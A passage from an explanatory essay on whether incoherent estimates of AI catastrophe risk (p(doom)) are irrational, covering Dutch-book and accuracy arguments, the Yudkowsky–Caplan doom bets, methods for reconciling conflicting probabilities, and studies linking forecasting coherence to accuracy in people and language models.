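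He answers the objection himself by supposing that people also accept bets that are better than fair. Suppose a coherent forecaster agrees with the first one about everything except the headline, which she puts at 31%. If the bookie offers her the reversed trades, she accepts them, because she pays 15 cents for a ticket she values at 31 cents and the other three trades are fair. She makes the same sure gain of 16 cents. But she would refuse to sell a ticket on catastrophe for 15 cents, so she avoids the sure loss. In this example, the incoherent forecaster is therefore exposed to a sure loss and gets no sure gain that the coherent one can't also get.

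That repairs the symmetry, but the argument still concerns money, and a practical disadvantage needn't reflect a fault in someone's opinions. David Christensen illustrated this by imagining "Bayesian Thought Police" who torture people for having incoherent credences. It would be foolish to be incoherent under such police, but the torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the victims' reasoning about the world.

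### The book as a sign of inconsistency

Ramsey objected to incoherence because it makes a person's choices depend on how someone presents the options to her. The example forecaster sells a ticket on catastrophe for 15 cents if the bookie asks for it whole, but pays 31 cents for the same ticket if he offers it in pieces. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency, because she gives two conflicting values to the same thing. On this reading, her 16-cent loss only illustrates the inconsistency, so it doesn't matter that she can refuse to bet or might end up on the winning side.

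Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, accepts that the Dutch book is a sign of inconsistency but doubts that the inconsistency lies in the forecaster's preferences. He imagines beings who have beliefs but no desires. If one of them were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, its beliefs would be defective even though it would never bet.

Christensen suggests that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. A person who is two-thirds confident in a claim is justified, other things being equal, in regarding odds of 2 to 1 as fair, whether or not she would take the bet. If her credences sanction odds for a set of bets that is certain to lose money, the credences themselves are defective, and she can discover this without checking any facts. He thinks the argument supports the rules of probability by showing how well they fit with our other intuitions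 about belief and betting, though he doesn't claim it is a conclusive proof.

Critics reply that Christensen's argument still depends on preferences, because adding up the bets requires that one bet doesn't change the value of another. He therefore later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fault might then lie in the combination of such an agent's beliefs and preferences, in which case we can't conclude that the same beliefs are faulty in everyone.

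A person can also be incoherent without giving two values to the same thing. Someone who has never heard that mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem might reasonably be 90% confident in it. If the rules require certainty about every mathematical truth, she violates them, even though she has only one opinion about the theorem. The encyclopedia concludes only that the argument shows incoherence is a flaw in a person's valuations, if her credences ought to guide how she values bets in the standard way.

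The example forecaster's mistake is much more like Ramsey's case than the Fermat case. She has two opinions about how likely catastrophe is, one that she states and one that follows from her scenarios. The other checks on p(doom) also compare a stated number with one that follows from the forecaster's other probabilities, so the Dutch-book argument is most convincing for the conflicts these checks uncover.

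### Bets that nobody can collect

If catastrophe means extinction, the catastrophe tickets in the trades above are worthless even when they win, because no one is alive to collect or pay. A forecaster who cares only about her own money would therefore pay nothing for such a ticket and sell one for any price she could get, whether she thinks extinction is 1% or 99% likely.

This makes her prices useless as evidence about her credences. She prices the tickets on extinction overall, extinction given a slowdown, and extinction given no slowdown at zero. Those prices are coherent, because 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 0 = 0, so the bookie can't exploit them. But her corresponding credences of 15%, 10% and 40% still conflict. Catastrophes that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem, because somebody might be able to pay the winner, though a dollar may no longer buy anything.

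Conditional bets have another problem when the condition is a secret. In an example Hájek adapts from Colin Howson, you think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would probably never know. Yet a bet that you know, conditional on their spying, is an excellent one, because once you find out that they are spying, you do know. A bet that people will detect AI systems' hidden goals, conditional on the systems having them, would have the same problem.

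A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives past the deadline avoids the problem of collecting, since it pays only if there are people around. The price the forecaster would pay for it depends on when she has to pay. If she pays after the deadline, she should be willing to give almost the full dollar, because she will never have to pay in the futures where the ticket loses. If she pays today, the money is gone in every future, including those where she could have enjoyed it before extinction. Ignoring interest, the ticket is then worth 85 cents to her if she gives extinction a 15% probability.

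The bookie could rebuild his set of bets with prepaid tickets. The forecaster buys a ticket on survival for 85 cents, sells one on survival given a slowdown for 90 cents and one on survival given no slowdown for 60 cents, and makes the fourth trade as before. She again loses 16 cents in every case. If it is clear before any extinction whether there has been a slowdown, the two can settle the refunds and the fourth trade in time, and nobody has to collect anything after an extinction.

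### The bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a real bet of this kind by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

Caplan later summed up the principle as "The optimist prepays the pessimist". In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), he announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the start of 2030.

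Both pessimists receive money now and repay twice as much if they are wrong. For someone who doesn't mind waiting for money, that is a good deal if extinction is more than 50% likely. Most people do mind. Suppose the pessimist would want a yearly return of r, after inflation, to wait for money that she was certain to receive. If p is her credence in extinction by the deadline and n is the number of years, the bet is worth taking if

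(1 + r)ⁿ ≥ 2 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 1 − (1 + r)ⁿ / 2.

| Return she wants for waiting | Lowest p for the 2017 bet (13 years) | Lowest p for the 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

A person who wants to borrow at 5.5% could accept the 2017 bet without believing in any danger. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles over the term of the bet. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. The 2026 bet is more informative because impatience matters less over its four-year term.

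Even so, a pessimist's reasons for taking such a bet may have little to do with her credence. Yudkowsky said his bet didn't necessarily express a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he said he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence. Another pessimist might want publicity for her cause. The optimist also has to worry about whether she will repay. If she reassures him by setting aside $200 in advance, she ties up more money than he gave her, so the bet no longer benefits her even if the world ends.

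Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is wrong for many of them. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, so it adds no more to the appeal of borrowing than a one-percentage-point cut in the interest rate would. Caplan's argument is much stronger against someone who gives extinction a 70% chance within three years, or about 33% a year. She should find almost any three-year loan a bargain, unless she has no use for the money or cares a great deal about being able to repay if she survives.

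### What remains if the bets are hypothetical

Nobody will place the full set of bets against a forecaster's p(doom), so the Dutch-book argument's value depends on what it shows as a thought experiment. It gives the forecaster no financial reason to change her numbers, but Christensen's reading of the argument doesn't depend on one. A 15% credence in extinction can justify regarding odds of 15 to 85 as fair, even if no bet on extinction could ever pay out.

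She can also compare probabilities without any prizes, so no winner has to collect. We can ask her how many of the 100 balls in an urn would have to be red for drawing a red ball to be exactly as likely as catastrophe. She says 15 if she answers from her headline probability and 31 if she works through her scenarios. This is the same conflict as in the Dutch book.

The double valuation can also affect real decisions. Suppose a government asks her how much to spend on a program that would remove the risk of catastrophe entirely. If the benefit is proportional to the risk removed, the program is worth about twice as much at 31% as at 15%. Her answer then depends on whether officials ask for her headline probability or the probabilities of her scenarios, which is the dependence on presentation that Ramsey thought absurd. People would be alive to receive the program's benefit, whereas nobody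 could collect a winning bet on extinction.

These examples won't persuade someone who denies that credences have anything to do with fair odds or with how much to spend. To persuade her, a defender of coherence needs an argument that doesn't rely on bets or decisions, such as the accuracy argument.

### Coherent credences can't be booked

The four premises alone don't give a reason to be coherent, because coherent people might be open to sure losses too. Hájek gives the example that everyone who breaks the rules of probability will eventually die, which is no reason to obey the rules because people who obey them die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently supplied the missing step by proving the converse theorem, that no Dutch book is possible against prices that obey the rules.

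If a single probability distribution fits all of a person's credences, every ticket at its fair price has an expected value of zero. Expected values add, so any finite package of these tickets also has an expected value of zero. A package that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so none of these packages can guarantee a loss.

The theorem covers bets that a person makes at one time, at prices that match her credences. A coherent person can still lose money if she changes her credences in a way the bookie can predict, as Carlsmith's forecaster does, or if she bets against somebody with better information.

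It also gives no advantage to moderate numbers. Imagine two forecasters who both think a slowdown is 50% likely:

| | Catastrophe given a slowdown | Catastrophe given no slowdown | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005% | 0.0015% | 0.001% |
| Pessimist | 99.85% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

Each headline probability is the average of the two conditional probabilities next to it, so a bookie can't guarantee a profit from either forecaster. Yet at least one of them must be badly wrong about the danger. If a ticket on catastrophe could be settled, the pessimist would buy it from the skeptic for 50 cents, and each would expect to gain almost 50 cents.

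A forecaster who is safe from a Dutch book can still lose more money than one who isn't. Hájek notes that a sure loss of a penny is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. If the pessimist pays her full price of 99.9 cents for a ticket and no catastrophe happens, she loses over six times as much on that one bet as the example forecaster loses on her four bets combined.

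## Which of the conflicting numbers is wrong

The example forecaster gave a 30% chance of a slowdown, a 10% chance of catastrophe with a slowdown and 40% without one, and a 15% chance of catastrophe overall. Her first three numbers imply an overall chance of 31%, and the bookie took 16 cents from her without needing to know which of the four was mistaken. She has to close that gap, but she can do it by changing the 15% or by changing the numbers that imply 31%.

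### Why the fault lies in the combination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think Ravi has good reasons only for the belief about income taxes, and an anarcho-capitalist only for the belief about taxes in general. Both can agree that he shouldn't hold both beliefs, and so can someone with no opinion about taxes.

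Philosophers call Ravi's problem a failure of structural rationality, meaning that his attitudes don't fit together. Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, explains that substantive rationality means responding correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what the evidence supports. The checks on p(doom) are structural, so a critic can run them without knowing anything about AI, but he can't learn from them which estimate fits the evidence.

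Conflicting numbers can each be reasonable on their own if the same evidence can justify slightly different opinions. The encyclopedia's example is someone whose evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in a claim, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. If she picks 0.61 for the claim and 0.40 for its negation, each credence is permissible, but they add up to 1.01.

The example forecaster could be in the same position on a larger scale. Suppose she has two colleagues who have read everything she has:

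| | Slowdown | Catastrophe given a slowdown | Catastrophe given no slowdown | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic colleague | 50% | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Pessimistic colleague | 30% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| Example forecaster | 30% | 10% | 40% | 15% |

Both colleagues are coherent. If both are also reasonable, then each of the forecaster's numbers is one that a reasonable person holds. Her mistake is to combine the optimist's probability of catastrophe with the pessimist's other probabilities.

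In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar point about experiments. A physicist derives a prediction from a theory together with many other assumptions, such as assumptions about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the experiment alone doesn't show which.

For example, in the 1840s Uranus wasn't where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were no more planets to find, and astronomers discovered Neptune close to where he had calculated. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he proposed another planet near the Sun, but no such planet exists. This time the error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

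An astronomer can at least treat the observed position of the planet as fixed. The forecaster has no such observation, because neither her 15% nor the 31% is a measurement of the risk. A critic could treat her scenarios as the data and her headline probability as the failed prediction, but could just as well do the reverse.

### Whether one number has to follow the others

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality ever requires people to resolve a conflict between their attitudes in one particular way. The encyclopedia describes Ava, an environmental activist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life but doesn't intend to do it. On the "narrow-scope" view, which Niko Kolodny defends, anyone who believes she ought to do something is rationally required to intend to do it, so Ava must form the intention. On John Broome's "wide-scope" view, rationality forbids only the combination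 of having the belief and lacking the intention. *Reasons and Rationality* describes such requirements as bans on combinations of attitudes. On this view, Ava can comply by dropping her belief, which is obviously what she should do.

In Kolodny's favor, though, it is odd to give up a belief about what you ought to do merely because you don't intend to do it. He also thinks the requirements concern how people form and revise their attitudes, and he doubts that there is always a reason to obey them. So he isn't committed to saying that Ava has a reason to plan a massacre. Worsnip agrees with Broome.

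Under one possible narrow-scope requirement, if the example forecaster's scenario estimates average 31%, she must put her headline at 31%. But the law of total probability is an equation, so it equally supports requirements to change her other numbers instead. If she keeps her 15% headline, her 30% chance of a slowdown and her 10% risk with a slowdown, she must put the risk without one at 17%. If she keeps her headline and both conditional risks, she must put the chance of a slowdown at 83%. If she followed all three requirements at once, her headline would be 31% and her other numbers would imply 11%, which would widen the gap from 16 points to 20.

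A defender of the narrow-scope view therefore needs a reason why one number should change to fit the others, and the axioms of probability don't supply one. Sometimes the reason is that the forecaster based one number on the others. If she based her headline probability only on her scenario estimates, she should change it to match them. Defenders of the wide-scope view can agree, since many of them accept separate rules about which attitudes a person may base on which. On either view, her critic has to know how she reached her numbers before he can say which should change.

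### The repairs open to the example forecaster

If the forecaster changes only one number, she has three options:

- raise the headline from 15% to 31%;
- lower the risk of catastrophe given no slowdown from 40% to about 17%;
- raise the chance of a slowdown from 30% to about 83%.

She can't resolve the conflict by changing only the 10% risk given a slowdown, because that risk would have to be negative. The futures without a slowdown already contribute more than her whole headline probability, so her numbers would conflict even if she had never estimated the risk given a slowdown. If she withdrew any one of the other three estimates instead, the remaining three would be consistent.

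So the mismatch is not evidence for or against the 10%. It rules out one way of revising her numbers but doesn't show which of the other ways is right.

To choose which number to change, she has to consider what each option implies about the world. An 83% chance of a slowdown means that governments will very probably cooperate on something most of them have barely discussed. If the risk without a slowdown is 17%, racing ahead is only seven percentage points more dangerous than slowing down. If she finds neither believable, she should raise her headline probability because of her views on governments and AI.

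She could also spread the change across several numbers, in infinitely many ways. For example, she could raise the chance of a slowdown to 45%, lower the risk without one to 30%, and raise her headline probability to 21%, without changing any number by more than 15 points.

### What the accuracy argument adds

The accuracy argument supports coherence without relying on bets. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.3 in catastrophe and 0.5 in no catastrophe. Each claim has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and her error is the sum of the squared differences between these values and her credences. If catastrophe happens, her error is (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.5)², or 0.74. If it doesn't, her error is (0 − 0.3)² + (1 − 0.5)², or 0.34.

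| Credence in catastrophe | Credence in no catastrophe | Error if catastrophe happens | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Moving to 0.4 and 0.6 lowers her error whatever happens, which means the new credences dominate the old ones. Bruno de Finetti proved that on this measure, for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set dominates it, and that nothing dominates a coherent set. He thought of the errors as practical penalties, but in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce treated them as a measure of how far a person's credences are from the truth. The argument borrows a principle from decision theory, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one should never choose an option if another is better in every possible state of the world.

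The last two rows of the table show the effect of restoring coherence by changing only one credence. Raising her credence in catastrophe to 0.5 increases her error from 0.34 to 0.50 if there is no catastrophe, and raising her credence in no catastrophe to 0.7 increases it from 0.74 to 0.98 if there is one. She can be sure of reducing her error only if she splits the change almost equally between the two credences.

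That doesn't mean that both of her credences were wrong. She may have had good evidence for 0.3 and 0.7 and written 0.5 by mistake. Then she should go back to 0.7, even though 0.4 and 0.6 would have been a guaranteed improvement on what she wrote. The equal split also depends on the score counting the two errors equally. If an error about catastrophe counted three times as much, moving to 0.35 and 0.65 would lower her total error whether or not the catastrophe happened.

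The guarantee disappears if we add up the plain differences instead of their squares. Her error is then 1.2 if catastrophe happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, both before and after she moves to 0.4 and 0.6. But there is good reason to prefer squares, because plain differences reward people for exaggerating. Someone who is 40% confident of catastrophe minimizes her expected plain error on that claim by reporting zero. With squared differences, she minimizes her expected error by reporting 40%.

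If each conditional estimate is scored only when its condition comes true, the example forecaster can also find a set of four numbers that is sure to reduce her total squared error. In one such set, the probability of a slowdown is about 32%, the probability of catastrophe is 2% with a slowdown and 32% without one, and the headline probability is 23%. Her estimate of catastrophe with a slowdown falls from 10% to 2%, although the 10% had nothing to do with the contradiction. A change that guarantees a smaller total error can therefore make a good estimate worse.

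### Treating the numbers as measurements

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that his theory of probability gave no guidance about which opinion to revise when opinions conflict. He thought people keep the opinions they feel sure of and give up the ones they don't, but he knew of no way to make "sure" precise. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) tried to make it precise. It compares someone whose probabilities conflict to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor adjusts all the measurements, rather than just one, until they are consistent with geometry, and he adjusts the less reliable ones more.

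For example, one of the three estimated how another of them would die: 33% from heart failure, 27% from cancer, 23% from any other disease and 12% from unnatural causes. These add up to 95%. If all four estimates are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the method adds 1.25 percentage points to each.

For a headline and a pair of scenarios, the method amounts to a weighted average. The example forecaster has in effect estimated the risk of catastrophe twice, once directly (15%) and once through her scenarios (31%). Suppose that all four of her numbers are equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated. An error of one point in the risk given a slowdown moves the 31% by 0.30 points, and an error of one point in the risk given no slowdown moves it by 0.70. An error of one point in the chance of a slowdown moves it by another 0.30, the difference between the two risks. The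 variance of the 31%, which measures how large its errors tend to be, is therefore roughly

0.30² + 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.67

times the variance of the direct estimate. Weighting each estimate by one over its variance gives

(0.15 / 1 + 0.31 / 0.67) / (1 / 1 + 1 / 0.67) = 25%.

Her other numbers move too, to about 33% for a slowdown and to risks of 7% with one and 33% without one. If she trusts her headline more or less than the other three, the answer changes:

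| Typical error in her headline, compared with each of the other three | Weight on the 31% | Reconciled headline |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 27% | 19% |
| The same | 60% | 25% |
| Twice as large | 86% | 29% |

The forecaster starts with her own opinion of how reliable each number is and uses the method to work out what follows from it. The method therefore can't establish on its own which number is wrong.

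Lindley and colleagues suggest that a person can measure how reliable her estimates are by asking how much each might change if she thought about it more. Most people's 50% for a coin toss would hardly change, but their probability that a thumbtack will land on its head might change a lot. The forecaster could write down a range for each of her numbers and give less weight to those with wide ranges. This is sensible, but an estimate can be stable for bad reasons. Scott Alexander admits that he may just be attached to his 20%, and this method would give far too much weight to a number that stayed the same out of habit.

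Her opinions about reliability might also be incoherent, in which case she would have to reconcile those first. The paper concedes that this leads to an infinite regress unless we assume coherence at some point.

Related errors can also make the reconciled figure less precise. In one of the paper's examples, a person gives a major energy crisis a 70% probability, but his estimates with and without a breakthrough in solar power imply 65%. The reconciled figure is 67%. If the errors in his estimates are unrelated, this figure is about three times as precise as the original 70%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 67% but only one and a half times as precise. A forecaster who makes all her estimates in one sitting, in the same pessimistic mood, should expect her errors to be related, so even perfect agreement between her headline probability and the one her scenarios imply would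 be weak evidence that either is right.

A reader who wants to use her forecast has a different task, because he cares about the risk itself, not what she really thinks. He can treat her numbers as evidence, and his answer may fall outside the range they span. In another of the paper's examples, a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 30% chance, and her reconciled probability of rain is 65%. An observer who knows that her opinions usually lean the right way but not far enough could reasonably conclude that rain is 77% likely.

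### Finding out why the numbers disagree

Averaging makes sense if both numbers are noisy estimates of the same thing. *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* (Brown and Lindley, 1978) describes a case where they weren't. A senior official at a US agency was weighing the harms that stored nuclear waste might cause. He judged that one death was as bad as twenty cases of sterility, and that the birth of one impaired child was as bad as two deaths. Together these imply that the birth of one impaired child is as bad as forty cases of sterility, but when he was asked to compare the two directly, he said it was as bad as 1.1 cases.

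Any average of 40 and 1.1 would have been meaningless. He had been thinking about sterility's effect on society, such as slower population growth, when he compared it with death, but about the anguish of the person affected when he compared it with the birth of an impaired child. Once he noticed this, he considered both effects in every comparison and removed the inconsistency without much trouble.

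The example forecaster may have made a mistake of this kind. Perhaps she counted only a signed treaty as a slowdown when she gave it a 30% chance, but pictured an all-out race when she put the risk without a slowdown at 40%. Many futures have neither a treaty nor a race. If she treats these futures as a separate scenario with a lower risk, the sum may come out much closer to 15%. She should look for an explanation like this before weighting her estimates.

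### When a mismatch does convict one number

Sometimes the other numbers have much better evidence behind them. Suppose a doctor knows from the records of thousands of patients that 1% of them have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Of 1,000 patients, 9 sick people and about 89 healthy ones will test positive, so a patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. If the doctor guesses 80%, the guess is wrong and should be replaced with 9%, not averaged with it.

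No part of a p(doom) rests on records like these, so forecasters will rarely be able to identify the wrong number this way. At most, a forecaster may know more about one part of the question than another. If she has studied arms control for twenty years but alignment only briefly, she should be more reluctant to change her probability of a slowdown than her estimate of the risk without one.

A number is also wrong if the forecaster miscalculated it from the others. The blogger who adjusted his 37.5% down to 3.38% should have got 5.1% from the same inputs. We can tell this without knowing the true risk.

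A forecaster can calculate correctly and still reject the result if she has more reason to doubt it than to believe the inputs. Carlsmith, for example, had grounds to revise his 2021 numbers when he realized that they implied less fear of the finished systems than he expected to feel. But she needs a positive reason to think the calculated figure is wrong, and shouldn't keep an old headline probability just because she hasn't got round to changing it.

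A mismatch can also show that a particular number is wrong, if no reasonable values of the others are consistent with it. Suppose all reasonable forecasters agree that a slowdown is at most 50% likely and that the risk without one is at least 30%. The headline probability must then be at least 0.50 × 0.30, or 15%, even if a slowdown removes the danger completely. A headline of 10% would be wrong for any values of the other numbers within those limits. The example forecaster's 15% is just possible, but only if she moves all three of her other estimates to the most favorable values allowed.

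This kind of argument that a number is wrong is only as strong as the agreement on its premises. A skeptic who puts the risk without a slowdown at 5% doesn't have to accept the 30%, just as Carlsmith didn't have to accept Kokotajlo's premise about early arrival.

### Whether the decomposed figure should always win

Many people assume, with some reason, that if a headline conflicts with a decomposition, the headline must be revised. Ayton and Pascoe describe the usual rationale, which is that people can hold only a limited amount of information in mind, so breaking a problem into parts lets them consider more. A forecaster who gives a headline in one go may forget about slowdowns, for example. But Ayton and Pascoe also point out that the parts still depend on judgment, usually to a large extent.

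Brown and Lindley noticed that when estimates conflict, decision analysts often automatically accept the one from the more complex model. They doubted that experienced analysts would defend this rule if someone stated it openly, but admitted that it was consistent with how they taught the subject in business schools in the early 1960s. They thought that some judgments deserve more weight than others, for instance because the person has more practice in making them, but not merely because they are part of a decomposition.

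One of their objections concerns forecasts that start from an earlier opinion and update it on new evidence. For example, an analyst might ask a forecaster how likely she would have thought catastrophe before she saw GPT-4, and how likely an AI as good as GPT-4 would have been in worlds that are heading for catastrophe. She can't forget GPT-4 when she answers the first question, and she has probably never thought about the second. Her direct estimate of the risk today may well be better than anything the analyst calculates from those answers.

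A forecaster can also break down the same question in several ways. Brown helped a US energy agency estimate quantities such as the electricity used for lighting in schools in the Northwest. His team could multiply the number of students by bulbs per student, hours per bulb and power per bulb, adjust a 1968 study for later changes, or scale up a survey from Washington, D.C. They had up to a dozen ways to estimate any one figure, and the results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more, even when each method looked reliable.

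The same thing can happen with p(doom). The example forecaster's slowdown scenarios imply 31%. Suppose she also calculates p(doom) from the odds that someone builds the dangerous systems, that alignment fails, and that catastrophe follows, and gets 18%. If a decomposed figure should always replace the headline one, her headline has to be both 31% and 18%.

The variance calculation shows when a decomposition deserves more trust than a direct estimate. In the example forecaster's case, the decomposed figure had 0.67 times the variance of her headline, because errors in the different parts partly cancel. Now take someone who gives a slowdown 10% and puts the risk at 5% with one and 90% without one. The variance of her decomposed figure is

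0.10² + 0.90² + 0.85² = 1.54

times that of a direct estimate, if all her numbers are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated. Nearly everything depends on one risk estimate, so there is little to cancel it out, and an error of one point in the chance of a slowdown moves the answer by 0.85 points. She should give her direct estimate about 61% of the weight.

These calculations assume that the estimates for the separate steps share no bias, and people who object to the multiple-stage fallacy reject that assumption. Soares kept a direct estimate higher than either of the products he got by multiplying his probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. That can be reasonable if he has reason to think his probabilities for the separate steps were too low, and he did offer some reasons. A forecaster who overrides her own decomposition without such reasons is ignoring some of her own beliefs.

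## Whether incoherent forecasters are less accurate

Nobody can yet check whether the example forecaster's 15% or the 31% her scenarios imply is closer to the truth. But researchers can give people and AI systems questions with known answers and see whether those whose probabilities conflict also make bigger errors.

Most earlier research found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, according to *How generalizable is good judgment*, a study of superforecasters. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, attributes this to the methods of studies from the 1980s and 1990s. Their samples were too small, and they squared people's accuracy errors but let their coherence errors cancel out. Someone whose probabilities added up to 110% on one question and 90% on the next could have counted as coherent. Later studies did find links, and superforecasters did better than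 other forecasters on tests of coherence.

### Giving coherent people more weight

If coherent people tend to be more accurate, giving them more weight should improve a group's average forecast. In 2008, Predd and colleagues' *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* introduced a way to combine forecasts even when experts contradict themselves or skip questions. According to Collins and colleagues, weighting by coherence improved that study's group forecasts about sports and the economy. Most of the 2008 study's researchers later extended the approach to US presidential elections.

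*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) reports experiments that show how the weighting works. Fifty-eight psychology undergraduates answered questions on 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, they gave the probabilities of four statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The two men can't both have been first, so the probability of the last statement must equal the sum of the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin.

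Suppose a student gives Armstrong 70%, Aldrin 20% and "one or the other" 60%. The nearest coherent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%, each 10 points from hers. Her incoherence is the distance between the two sets of answers, √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. The larger this distance, the less her answers count in the group's average.

The 2013 analysis found improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a different measure of error. They first replaced everyone's answers with the nearest coherent ones, so that any further gain had to come from the weights. They then simulated groups of up to 100 people by drawing students at random. In the best case, weighting by coherence cut the average error by 21.4%.

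Weighting worked better for the 30 students who answered the related statements far apart, with all the other topics in between, than for the 28 who answered them one after another. Collins and colleagues explain this by noting that correct answers are always coherent. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give consistent answers however much time passes between them, but a student who is guessing will probably forget her earlier guesses and contradict them. If the related statements come together, she can make her guesses coherent without knowing the answer.

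Students' coherence on some topics was also a poor predictor of their accuracy on others. When the researchers weighted each student's answer by her coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved a little if the statements on a topic were presented far apart, and hardly at all if they were presented together. Coherent probabilities about elections are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's p(doom) is accurate.

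In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people used background statistics to calculate probabilities about two species of turtle. Weighting by coherence helped here too, but for a different reason. People had to do the same calculation to give coherent answers as to give correct ones.

### Tests that identify good forecasters

Psychologists can test whether people understand the rules of probability instead of checking their forecasts for contradictions. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire on rules such as how the probability of two events both happening relates to the probability of each. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people with higher scores on the questionnaire made more accurate forecasts. These scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic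 measure in the study.

A one-hour test associated with the Forecasting Research Institute gives similar evidence. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The test also includes real forecasting questions, so the 75% doesn't measure how much coherence contributes. According to a commentary on an earlier version, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* and published in the newsletter Telling the Future, the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation. The commentary adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones.

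People who understand probability tend to forecast better, at least on questions that resolve during a tournament. They may still hold incoherent opinions about AI, and someone who fails a test of probability may happen to be right about AI.

### Why details can make an event seem more likely

Some kinds of incoherence are so common that we learn little about an individual from them. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Giving two things together a higher probability than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

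Professional forecasters have also given higher estimates for a more detailed story. Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, and this second group gave the higher estimates. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual contradicted herself. The same was true in the AI Impacts survey, where naming a loss of control raised the answers.

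Tversky and Derek Koehler later found that people tend to judge an event more likely when a question spells out its parts. For example, they give heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" a higher total share of deaths than they give natural causes as a whole. Similarly, someone who counts each possible future only once might still put AI catastrophe at 10% but give 4% to takeover, 4% to engineered pandemics, 3% to war and 3% to all other AI catastrophes, for a total of 14%.

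The gap doesn't show whether 10% or 14% is better. The list may have reminded her of dangers she had overlooked, or she may have given every item a few percentage points just because it was listed. The example forecaster's 31% could be too high because she vividly pictured a reckless race, or her 15% could be too low because she didn't picture one.

### Consistency checks on language models

Language models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask one model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, where it can't see its earlier answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten consistency checks to eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known outcomes.

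The study measured inconsistency in two ways. The first was the profit a bookie could guarantee by betting against the model. The second was a statistical test that compared the model's answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how often each event happens. The study measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes.

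The table gives some of the correlations between inconsistency and Brier score. A positive number means that the more inconsistent forecasters made larger errors.

| Check | Platform questions: profit | Platform questions: statistical | News questions: profit | News questions: statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
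| Law of total probability | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

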